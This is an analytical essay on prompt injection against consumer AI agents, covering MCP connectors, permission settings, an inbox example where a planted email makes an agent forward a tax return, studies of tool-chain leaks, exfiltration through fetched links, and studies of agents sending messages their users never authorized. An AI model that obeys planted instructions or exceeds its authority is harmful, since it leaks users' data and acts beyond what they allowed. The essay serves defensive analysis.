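# Consumer AI agents and prompt injection: how users come to assemble the system and carry the remaining risk

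## How a consumer agent is put together and how prompt injection reaches it

A consumer AI agent is software that carries out tasks for an individual in that person's own accounts. It can read email, search stored files, add entries to a calendar or place an order, and it works out the steps itself. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both work this way. In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The damage depends partly on the user, who chooses which accounts the agent can reach and approves or refuses some of its actions.

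### The model, its tools and the user's accounts

The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model alone only produces text. A tool is a function, such as searching the inbox, opening a file or sending a message, that the model can call by producing text in an agreed format. The scaffolding (in a consumer product, the application around the model) runs the function and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then chooses the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

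Nobody writes that sequence of steps in advance. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, point out that this is what makes agents useful, since an agent that hits an error ought to try something else. It also defeats the usual security review, in which an engineer reads fixed code and traces the paths through it before release. (All three work for companies that sell security or compliance products, so they have an interest in the problem, but the point about fixed code doesn't depend on that.)

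Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* sorts tools into read tools, which fetch content, and write tools, which change something, such as by creating an invitation, deleting a file or clicking on the screen. It treats write tools as inherently riskier. Read tools also matter because an attacker's text reaches the agent through them.

Most people give an agent tools indirectly, by switching on a connector, which links the agent to an outside account such as email or cloud storage. OpenAI calls much the same thing a connected app. According to Anthropic's guide to connectors, Claude inherits the user's existing permissions in the connected service. The agent can therefore generally open any file the user can open there, even if the file is unrelated to the current task.

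Many connectors rely on a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent. Tool servers usually use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before then, as Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explained, each new data source needed its own custom implementation. The MCP documentation compares the standard to a USB-C port, which lets different devices use the same connector. Errico and colleagues illustrate the roles with a flight booking. The *host* is the assistant application that the traveller uses. The *server* belongs to the booking system and offers tools for searching flights, choosing seats and paying. A *client* passes messages between the host and the server. Each client connects to exactly one server, and the servers operate independently, so a calendar server has no access to what an email server has returned.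 The host receives the results from both servers, and the model reads them there.

Connecting two systems used to require engineers, who read the specifications, reviewed the security properties and added guardrails. As Errico and colleagues observe, MCP lets end users connect systems without an engineer. A Claude user can add a custom connector by pasting in a server's address, and Anthropic warns that it has not verified these services. A listing in the official MCP registry gives little more assurance. When Errico and colleagues wrote, in late 2025, publishers had to prove that they owned a code repository or a domain, but the registry required no code review, security audit or malware scan.

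### What the user decides, and when

Switching on a connector determines what the agent can reach. The user signs in to the outside service, reviews the requested access, and approves it. Users usually do this once, perhaps months before a task in which that access matters.

A standing permission is a rule that settles later actions without a new dialog. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything (not every account or app offers all four). According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, changing a permission only changes when ChatGPT asks before using the access an app already has. Users can easily mistake this setting for a limit on access, but to remove access they have to disconnect the app.

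In a confirmation, the agent pauses before a proposed action, and the user allows or refuses it. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the action. For some personal accounts, the card also has an "Always allow" button, which turns an answer given mid-task into a standing permission. Anthropic's browser extension similarly lets the user allow either a single action or everything the agent later does on that website.

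The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires hosts to obtain explicit user consent before they invoke any tool. A standing permission presumably counts as consent to many invocations at once. The tool server can also affect whether a confirmation dialog appears. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes how an application might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server labels it read-only, and ask for confirmation if the label is "destructive". The specification warns hosts not to rely on these labels unless they trust the server. A user who installs a tool server may therefore influence which confirmations appear later, probably without knowing it.

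### The inbox example

Suppose a person has connected an agent to their email, calendar, cloud files and shopping account, and asks it to summarize their inbox. One of the new messages is from a stranger and contains a passage instructing AI assistants to find the user's latest tax return and forward it to an outside address.

1. The application gives the model the user's request and a list of the tools that the four connectors provide.
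2. The model calls the tool that reads email. The email connector returns the new messages, the stranger's among them.
3. The application adds all this text to the model's context, alongside the user's request.
4. The model takes the stranger's passage for part of the job. It calls the file tool, and the cloud storage service hands over the tax return.
5. The model calls the tool that sends email, with the tax return attached and the stranger's address filled in. This is an *injected action*, one that the agent takes or proposes because of a prompt injection and not because the user asked.
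6. If a standing permission covers sending, the message goes out. If not, the application shows a confirmation, and the tax return stays or goes according to the user's answer. (Some products put an automated check at this point instead.)

Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reports that Claude's Gmail connector can send messages, and recommends having it ask for approval every time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a real message that outside researchers reported in 2025. The message posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and was meant to make ChatGPT take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to an outside site. In testing, it worked half the time when the user had asked for deep research on the day's email. Other writers call attacks like this indirect prompt injection, and NIST calls them agent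 hijacking.

It is hard to say which part of the inbox agent failed. The email service delivered an email, the connector returned messages its user was allowed to read, the storage service released a file to someone with permission to open it, and the sending tool sent what it received. Errico and colleagues describe a software bug as behaviour that contradicts the program's logic, and a misconfiguration as something that exposes a capability the operator never meant to grant. Neither description fits, since the user did mean to let the agent read mail, open files and send messages.

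That leaves the model, which did follow the wrong person's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this isn't an ordinary defect either. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats those contents as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges manipulates into acting for them. Here, the agent had access to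 the tax return that the stranger lacked.

An attack of this kind needs both a way to influence the system, which OpenAI calls a source, and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, which it calls a sink. Anthropic describes nearly the same pair as reading content from outside the user's trusted boundary and being able to take actions that could harm the user. In the inbox example, the email connector supplies both, because strangers can write to the inbox and the agent can send from it. Cloud storage adds data worth stealing. The calendar is a second source, since strangers can send invitations, and the shopping account is a second sink. Each of the four is reasonable to connect, but that doesn't establish the *composition claim*, which is that the assembled system of model, application, connectors and permissions is acceptably secure as a whole.

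### Injected actions, mistakes and overreach

Agents also do unwanted things with no attacker involved. NIST's notice distinguishes attacks such as indirect prompt injection from the risk that an uncompromised model does harm, and research on how well users supervise agents needs a similar distinction.

The agent makes a *mistake* when it tries to do what the user asked and gets it wrong, for example by reporting that a dentist's appointment is on Tuesday when the email gives Thursday. *Overreach* is an action beyond what the user asked for, as when the agent summarizes the inbox correctly and then accepts a meeting invitation that nobody told it to accept. Forwarding the tax return is also overreach, because a request for a summary doesn't cover it. An action can be both injected and overreach, since "injected" refers to its cause and "overreach" to how it compares with the request.

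*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes two experiments that measured overreach without an attacker. In one, the user let the agent handle a certain kind of request from a certain person, who later asked for something else. Across 300 such scenarios in email, code, project management and finance, three models carried out between 30% and 36% of the out-of-scope requests when they had no earlier exchanges to learn from. After a run of normal requests, the rate fell from 30% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32% to 24% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 36% to just under 25% for GPT-5.4.

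The other experiment used 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for two things: an internal task that the user had authorized and a message to an outsider that the user had not authorized. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent none, and GPT-5.2 sent them in 12% of the threads. The exact percentages are only a rough guide because language models generated the scenarios and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, much of this overreach occurred because users hadn't stated a limit, which is a very common omission.

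The distinction matters when reading any study of approvals, because a person who catches an agent's mistakes may not catch injected actions at the same rate. An attacker can word the planted text so that the resulting action looks like part of the job, whereas an agent's mistakes aren't deliberately disguised.

### Why training leaves some risk

Companies train their models to recognize and refuse planted instructions, and they add filters that scan incoming content. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that these defenses can't be enough for an agent working entirely on its own. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the department head has approved it. Many legitimate emails also contain instructions, so the agent needs to know whether the department head really approved the refund, and it may have no way to find out.

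Their proof compares a true claim, which the agent should act on, with an attacker's forgery, which looks identical to the agent but which it should refuse. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It therefore obeys the forgery with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates always add up to 1, so training can reduce one only by increasing the other. An agent that obeys one in twenty of these forgeries will refuse nineteen in twenty of the genuine requests that look the same.

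The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only cases that the agent cannot tell apart. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show such cases will always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can check. It might verify a sender's identity cryptographically, look the claim up in outside records, or ask the user, and each check removes some of the ambiguity. The paper says that defences are not futile, but claims that attackers can keep inventing contexts that the available checks don't cover.

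The inbox example is one of the easier cases. Nobody who asks for a summary needs a file forwarded, so a rule that summaries never send anything would stop the attack with almost no loss of usefulness. The argument is much stronger when the user says "deal with my email", because some forwarding is then legitimate and the agent has to judge which. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against such broad instructions. When the agent can't judge, one of the remaining checks is to ask the user for confirmation.

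### Residual risk and safety cases

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are applied. David C uses the term for prompt injection, which he expects no product to remove completely, and concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Anthropic tells Cowork users that, even with all its protections in place, the chances of an attack are "still non-zero". David C is writing for organizations, where security teams and risk owners can decide whether that risk is acceptable, but a person connecting a shopping account at home has neither.

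Other industries often justify a remaining risk with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A proper safety case starts with development and continues until the system is retired. AI developers have taken up the idea since 2024, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI versions mostly argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. They note that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests are only one step. They also note that safety cases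 and security cases have historically been separate fields, so it isn't obvious how well the method carries over to a problem that involves an attacker.

The standard definition they quote requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Somebody can write down that environment for a nuclear plant, but the inbox agent's environment consists of four accounts, their contents, and the permissions the user has set. It changes whenever the user switches on another connector.

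## Why separately checked parts do not make a checked agent

A model provider can test how often its model follows planted instructions, and the maker of an email connector can test whether it returns the right messages to the right person. Even if both test carefully and get good results, the composition claim for the inbox agent doesn't follow. The argument for this has four premises.

1. The model provider's claim is conditional on the tools. It covers the tools in the provider's tests and others that are enough like them.
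2. The tool vendor's claim is conditional on the model, the application and the user's other tools.
3. Together, these claims show that the whole is secure only if someone shows that all their conditions hold at once.
4. In a consumer product, only the user knows the final combination.

If all four are true, either the user makes the composition claim or nobody does.

### Claims that depend on the other parts

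The first premise has good experimental support. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) built ten chains of three real tools each. The first tool in a chain fetched a page or email with planted instructions, the second read private data, and the third sent the data out. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using its default model setting and no confirmations. A chain made of a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail leaked the data in eight of ten runs, while a chain that ended at a music-collection site never did. Nine of the ten chains leaked at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs leaked overall. The researchers attribute the difference to how naturally the tools fit together, since a model is more easily persuaded to email a file than to publish someone's work plans as the name of a record collection. An agent's leak rate therefore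 varies with the tools connected to it, even when the model setting stays the same.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the second premise in *When MCP Servers Attack*. They wrote a malicious tool whose description contained misleading instructions. With GPT-4o as the model, the attack worked in all 15 trials in an application built on the open-source framework fast-agent, but in none of the trials in Cursor. When they gave the fast-agent application Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives its model) and kept the tool and model the same, the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%.

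Verdicts on applications also don't last. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tried four attacks of this kind on seven applications and found strong guardrails in Claude Desktop and high susceptibility in Cursor. A few months earlier, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had found no such gap. Their poisoned description worked every time in both applications with Claude Sonnet 4. The two studies used different attacks and probably different versions of the applications, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but a tool vendor could not have relied on either result for long.

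The third premise is mostly a matter of logic, but a real case makes it easier to see. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one from the security researchers at Snyk Labs. An agent has two tool servers, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files into plain text. The user asks for a summary of a page. The page contains hidden instructions to read a local file with the second server and send the contents out through the first. Both servers work as their makers intended. The system lacks a rule that text from a web page can't authorize the agent to read a file and send it somewhere, and neither server is in a position to enforce that rule.

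Zheng and colleagues then looked for such failures systematically. They translated the specifications of five agent protocols, including MCP, into formal models and wrote 43 security rules for what may cross the boundary when two protocols or servers work together. A model checker, a program that searches possible sequences of steps, found ways to break 30 of them. For two chained MCP servers, the arrangement closest to a consumer agent, it broke five of the seven rules. No protocol made anyone responsible for security at the boundary.

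The figure of 30 out of 43 counts failures that the specifications permit, and is little guide to how often they happen. The researchers chose the rules themselves, and their models allow planted text to steer the agent without estimating how often it would steer a real language model. The result does show that someone could check each protocol alone and miss these failures.

Sometimes the parties' assumptions about each other don't match. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, ran a scanner over 177 tools from 20 widely used MCP servers. It flagged 143 tools as open to prompt injection, and the researchers read the source code of those 143. They found that 132 (92.3%) passed outside content to the model without removing or neutralizing instructions in it. Five tools filtered the content partially and six effectively. The percentage covers only the flagged tools,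 but even if the other 34 all filtered effectively, the share for the whole sample would be about 75%.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the MCP specification requires servers to sanitize what their tools return, but the reference software kit for building servers does no sanitizing. An application developer who trusts the specification and a server developer who trusts the kit will each assume that the other has handled the problem. A tool vendor could still reasonably argue that the model or the application should cope with injected instructions, because no filter recognizes every instruction written in ordinary prose.

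The protocol does little to help the application notice this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) points out that MCP servers declare their own capabilities when they connect, and neither the client nor any third party verifies the declaration. When several servers are connected, text from one can influence calls to another, and nothing tracks where that text came from.

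The fourth premise would be more accurate if it said that only the user chooses the combination and knows what it is for, and that the company could know much of the rest if it looked. Cowork tasks run on Anthropic's servers and use connectors saved to the user's account, so the company's systems must hold a list of what each user has connected. The list doesn't show which correspondents the user trusts, what the user wants done, or what a stranger's custom server does with a request.

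### Counting the paths

The number of things to check grows faster than the number of connectors. A connector can have any of three properties: it can read outsiders' content, it can expose private data, and it can send something out or take some other action. A *path* is one way for an outsider's text to enter the agent and cause it to retrieve private data and send that data out. If *r* connectors have the first property, *p* the second and *s* the third, there are *r* × *p* × *s* paths.

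Suppose a user has connected three services that let in outsiders' text (email, a shared calendar and web search), three that hold private data (cloud storage, a notes app and a health tracker) and two that can send data out (a messaging app and a social media account). If each service does only one of these things, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths from an outsider to a leak. Adding one more service that can send increases the number of paths to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, but someone who checks services one by one has only gone from eight checks to nine.

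Real connectors overlap, and then even a few are enough. The inbox example has two ways in (email and the calendar), two stores of private data (email and cloud storage) and two ways to act (email and the shopping account), so its four connectors produce eight paths. One of the eight runs through email alone. (The four that end at the shopping account lead to an order, and they leak data only if the order has somewhere to put it, such as a gift message.)

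Zhao, Hou and colleagues surveyed real tools for nearly the same three properties. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public servers, picked out the risky ones from their descriptions, and ran those to see what they could do. They confirmed that 487 tools could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two could do all three. A reviewer who looked for tools that can complete the theft alone would find those two and clear the rest. But there are 487 × 406 × 190, or about 37.6 million, ways to pick one tool for each role. Nobody will install more than a tiny fraction of these combinations, and some would make absurd chains like the one that ended at the music site.

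An attacker's chance of success depends on how likely each path is to work and how independent the paths are, as well as on how many there are. If each of 18 paths had an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tried them all would have about a 17% chance (1 − 0.99^18) of succeeding at least once. With 27 paths, the chance would be about 24%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the same model controls the agent's actions on every path. If a single weakness opened either all the paths or none, the attacker's chance would stay at 1% however many paths there were. The real figure is somewhere between these extremes, and finding it requires testing the combination.

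### Rules for breaking a path

Because the formula is a product, the number of paths falls to zero if any factor is zero. In the example, a user can go from 18 paths to none by disconnecting both sending services. Anthropic, the programmer Simon Willison and Meta have each published guidance based on removing a necessary ingredient, but they define the ingredients differently.

Anthropic's rule for Cowork users has the two familiar conditions: the agent reads content from outside the user's "trust boundary", and it can do harm. Anthropic says removing either makes attacks "more difficult". The rule covers any harm, including a payment or deletion that leaks no data. But access to private data isn't a separate condition, so the rule doesn't count keeping files out of the agent's reach as a protection, though the same page recommends it elsewhere. The trust boundary is also hard to draw. Anthropic's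 examples of sources a user might trust are personal files and company communications, but personal files can include a PDF downloaded from a stranger's site, and a colleague can forward an outsider's email.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. It advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three together, but a single connector can supply all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests that exposed what it had read. The rule covers only data theft, so following it does not prevent an agent from reading a malicious email and deleting a year of photographs.

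Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it changes state or communicates externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant much like the inbox agent. Its developer can remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or remove C by letting it send only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

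The Rule of Two covers the deleted photographs because C includes any change of state, but it allows A and C together if B is absent. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that this pair can still do harm. An agent that reads strangers' comments and can edit a public web page could wreck the page without touching private data. Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security principles and says a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule is also written for developers, who can decide in advance what a session may access. A user who leaves every connector on will probably break it in every session.

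This guidance depends on someone knowing which properties a tool has, and that isn't always obvious. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack on the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages. Requesting a page also transmits its address, which an attacker can use to carry data, even though fetching seems only to involve reading. Anthropic had therefore limited the tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited this by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. Planted instructions directed Claude to spell out the user's details by following the links, so the site's owner could read the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

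Willison also reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. These emails could contain images that loaded from outside sites when the user opened them, and the requests for those images could carry data out. A user who had carefully listed which connectors could send to strangers would have left both of these tools off the list.

### Who is in a position to assess the whole

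Anyone who claims that the assembled agent is safe needs to know what its parts do and how often they fail in combination. They also need a way to test the whole agent and the power to change its design if it does badly in those tests.

Errico and colleagues argue that MCP blurs the boundary between developers and end users. They imagine a product manager who saves time by connecting an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. An attacker who can plant text in any one of these systems may be able to extract data from all of them. The product manager is doing systems integration, but nobody validates or traces how data flows between the systems. That was the developer's job, and the product manager has taken it over, probably without noticing and with few of the developer's means of doing it.

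A user knows the names of the connectors but may not know the many tools each one can contain. Errico and colleagues counted over 90 tools in GitHub's official server, including some that delete files. Nearly all applications enable new tools automatically when a server adds them, so the list can grow after the user has approved it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues advise people who install tool servers on their own computers to inspect the source code and to run the servers with as few privileges as possible. This is sound advice for programmers who have the time. But the community-built server for Google Workspace in the sample that Zhang and colleagues examined has almost 19,000 lines of code, and few of the people who want an agent to organize their calendar can read any of it. Of the 18,770 servers that Zhang and colleagues found in the official MCP registry, 3,007 (16%) ran remotely and offered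 neither a released package nor a link to source code, which left users with no code to inspect.

Even an expert may not be able to confirm that a server is safe by reading its code. Zhao, Liu and colleagues note that a server's setup instructions can make the application fetch the latest version at every launch, so a malicious version can replace a safe one after the inspection. Errico and colleagues describe a case from September 2025 in which an unofficial server for the email service Postmark, downloaded about 1,500 times a week, received an update that silently copied every outgoing email to an attacker.

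Automatic scanners don't yet fill the gap. Zhao, Liu and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers and ran two popular scanners on them. One caught only four. The other did much better but missed many attacks that relied on misleading text, and it took around ten minutes and $0.50 per server. A more basic problem is that inspection and scanning are mainly ways to find a bad part, and there wasn't one in the Snyk case.

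The user has no failure rates either. Published rates are for other people's combinations of parts, and the experiments above show how much changing one part can affect the rate. To be 95% confident that a given attack works less than 1% of the time on one path, the user would have to see it fail 299 times in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Testing 18 paths this way would take 5,382 attempts, all against the user's own live accounts, and a real attacker would keep changing the wording.

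The user's strongest point is control over the design. Disconnecting a service takes a moment and works whatever the model does, but it removes useful paths along with dangerous ones. The user can't retrain the model or make the application block file searches triggered by text from a web page.

The company behind the application and the tool vendor each have a different share of what is needed:

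| What an assessor needs | User | Company behind the application | Tool vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the parts | Chooses the connectors and knows what they are for, but rarely what each tool can do | Knows its own application and can list the user's connectors, but may not know what outside servers do | Knows its own server |
| Failure rates | Has none for this combination | Can measure them for any combination it chooses to test | Can measure them only for the models and applications it picks |
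| Means to test | Would have to attack live accounts | Can run thousands of attacks on dummy accounts | Can test its own server, with guesses about the rest |
| Power to change the design | Can disconnect services and set permissions | Can change filters, permissions and what one tool's output may trigger | Can narrow its tools and what they return |

Nobody has everything, but the company comes much closer than the other two, particularly when it also makes the model.

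Businesses that use agents have someone to do this work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assigns security teams to verify whom an agent acts for and whether its tasks stay within permitted bounds. Errico and colleagues recommend that an organization keep a private registry of approved servers, fix each server's version, and repeat the whole review before accepting an update. They say this is meant to take the burden off individual users who lack security expertise.

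### Objections

Only users know what they intend and which sources they trust. No company can know whether "deal with my email" includes sending last year's receipts to the accountant. Some would therefore say that the user is the right person to assess the agent. Anthropic says it designed Cowork to let users customize Claude according to their own risk tolerance and trusted boundaries. It also holds them responsible for what Claude does on their behalf.

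But it shows only that the assessment needs information from the user. Patients know their own symptoms and allergies and decide which side effects they can put up with, but it doesn't follow that they should work out for themselves whether their prescriptions interact. Similarly, an agent could ask its user which correspondents they trust, and the company could still establish what happens when a message from someone else arrives.

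A second objection is that people have always combined software from different makers. A home computer may have fifty programs on it, and nobody has checked that particular combination, yet we don't usually say that its owner has taken on an engineer's job. This objection has some merit. Personal computers have not normally been checked as a whole, and people have been harmed as a result, for example by malicious browser extensions and document macros.

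Agents differ from ordinary programs only in degree, but the difference is large. Ordinary programs exchange data in ways that a programmer specified. A word processor doesn't start searching the disk because a letter contains an instruction to do so, unless it has a bug, which the vendor is responsible for fixing. In an agent, the model decides each time how the parts exchange data, and this is an intended feature. Zheng and colleagues note that there is usually an obvious person to tell about a flaw in a single protocol or product, but often no such person for a flaw in a combination.

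The argument would also weaken if models refused planted instructions from every tool. The condition in the first premise would then be trivial, and the model alone would provide security against prompt injection. Some test results make this plausible. When Zhao, Hou and colleagues tried one chain across several models and applications, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Willison describes a July 2026 evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent.

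Even so, 75 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of nearly 4%, and the larger test covered a coding agent with its automated checks switched on, not a household's mixture of connectors. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also describe forgeries that look identical to genuine requests. Whether a model can tell them apart depends on what its tools let it check, so a condition on the tools still applies.

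Finally, it seems a company could assure a limited set of combinations in advance, so the user isn't the only one who could ever make the composition claim. A menu of ten connectors allows 1,023 different combinations, few enough to test automatically. The company might not need to test them all, since removing a connector from a safe set usually removes paths without creating new ones. It could also impose fixed limits that hold for many combinations at once, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does by restricting outgoing requests. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of its three properties a call involves, so that an application could allow an action, block it or ask for approval according to its developer's policy. These declarations would need checking, since nobody currently verifies the descriptions that servers provide.

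Such a guarantee would have to state which versions of the model and the connectors it covers, and what it assumes about who can write to the user's accounts. The company would have to repeat the tests when any of these changed. The guarantee couldn't cover the millions of possible chains among public tools. A user who pastes in the address of a custom server would no longer be covered, and the application could tell them so before it connects.

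## What companies' terms, help pages and settings ask of users

Companies assign users their share of the work piecemeal, through a clause at the end of a help page, safety advice, a warning beside a setting and a menu of permissions.

### Responsible for every action

Anthropic ends its safety guidance for Cowork by telling users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. The guidance lists messages, purchases, any data that Claude reads or changes, scheduled tasks, and computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the equivalent page for its browser extension, has nearly the same clause. Both pages also make users responsible for following other websites' terms, including any restrictions on automated access.

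Neither clause has an exception for prompt injection. A user could argue that an injected action isn't performed "on your behalf", since they never asked for it and an attacker benefits. But both pages warn about prompt injection at length, and most readers would take a clause about "all actions" to include it. (Whether a court would enforce the clause is a separate matter.)

Anthropic also tells users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection, but says they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". It asks them to look for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files or websites the user didn't mention, or a task growing beyond what the user asked for. If something feels off, it tells them to stop the task immediately.

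These instructions are compatible, since a user can supervise a job without checking every step, but they assume that an injected action will look odd. In the inbox example, a user who asked for a summary and saw Claude open a tax return would have good reason to stop it. A user who had said "deal with my email" would find it harder to tell whether that was wrong, because Claude often has to open files the user didn't mention to complete such a task. Anthropic also acknowledges that when Claude works without pausing for approval, it could follow planted instructions before the user notices, and stopping the task won't recall an email that has already been sent.

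Simon Willison has objected that it isn't fair to tell people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions of this kind. In Anthropic's internal tests of the browser extension, fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded. At that rate, most users will never see a successful attack, so anyone who does will have to recognize it without practice.

The mismatch between users' responsibility and their ability to supervise is clearest with scheduled tasks. These run in the cloud, even when the user's computer is off, and Anthropic says nobody can monitor them in real time. It advises users to review the results after each run and not to schedule tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or make purchases. Users are still responsible under the terms for whatever the tasks do.

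Much of the remaining advice lists uses to avoid. Anthropic strongly advises against using the browser extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information, open work accounts with sensitive company data, or interact with sites containing other people's personal information. Taken literally, the last item covers webmail and social networks. A user who followed all this advice would be fairly safe, but would give up many of the errands that make a browser agent attractive.

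The software enforces only some of this advice. Anthropic blocks the extension from adult sites and known sources of pirated content, prohibits it from trading stocks, and makes it ask the user before opening a financial site. The company mentions no similar block for medical, legal or work sites. It recommends using a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. This is probably the most useful suggestion on the page, because it works even if the user doesn't notice an attack.

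### Warnings and the case for choice

OpenAI has put more of its effort into warnings. *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a setting that lets ChatGPT use every tool a custom MCP server offers, including tools that change or delete things. It calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and says it is for developers who understand how to configure and test apps safely. But anyone with a Plus subscription can turn it on. They then have to watch for prompt injections, mistakes that could destroy data, and malicious servers that try to steal information. Before approving a write action, they should carefully review the input ChatGPT will send to the tool. They can expand this input and read it as JSON, a structured text format programmers use.

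Users no longer need this mode to add a server. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, they can now add one from the Plugins page after reading a risk warning and ticking a box marked "I understand and want to continue". They have to do this for each server, so they see the warning when they are making the decision, which is better than a general warning they might have read months earlier. But a setting with "developer" in its name probably discouraged some people who weren't developers, and a checkbox is unlikely to.

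The two OpenAI pages also conflict on what a personal account can do. According to the developer mode page, Plus and Pro subscribers can use both read and write tools. According to the newer page, only business and education customers get full support, and Pro subscribers can connect custom servers only to read and fetch. A user who read both pages still wouldn't know whether a server they added could change their data.

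OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a short list of the company's own features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex would carry a standard label, "Elevated Risk". One of these features lets Codex connect to the internet. Its settings screen shows the label and explains what will change, what risks this may bring, and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once better safeguards have made it safe enough for general use.

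OpenAI argues that these features are still worth offering because ChatGPT can do more with access to a person's apps and the web. It admits that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some of the resulting risks, but it says some users may be comfortable with those risks and believes people should be able to decide for themselves. Anyone who would rather not take the risk can leave the features off or, since June 2026, turn on Lockdown Mode in a personal account.

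This is a reasonable position. Someone who wants help sorting recipes has much less to lose than someone who keeps clients' medical records on the same computer, so one fixed level of caution wouldn't suit both. A company also treats its customers better by admitting to an unsolved problem than by keeping quiet about it.

Some academic work also supports giving users a large role. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people have to take part in an agent's security decisions because some of those decisions depend on facts that aren't in the request, which even a perfect model couldn't supply. They also argue that having people state their intentions is more reliable than having a model infer them. If a user allows an agent to read only one folder, ordinary software can check every file request against that rule. If a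 model instead has to judge which files are relevant to the task, an attacker can try to influence that judgment.

Users need to know roughly how large the risk is, and they can learn little about that from a label. OpenAI labels individual features and wants people to get the same guidance wherever a feature appears, but the danger of a feature such as internet access depends on what else the agent can reach. It is small if the agent works in an empty folder and much larger if the folder contains passwords. OpenAI's announcement also gives no failure rates.

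### What business customers get

OpenAI tells businesses that they too are responsible for vetting the custom apps they build or add, and that all technical, usage and policy checks should pass before they deploy one. Unlike consumer accounts, business accounts include tools for doing this, and someone other than the user operates them.

In a ChatGPT workspace, only an administrator or owner can publish a custom server for colleagues. ChatGPT then uses a snapshot of the server's tools, so changes by the server's developer have no effect until an administrator has reviewed them. In Enterprise and Education workspaces, new actions start switched off, and the administrator sees what has changed in existing ones. This removes much of the weakness that let a malicious update copy other people's email in the Postmark case.

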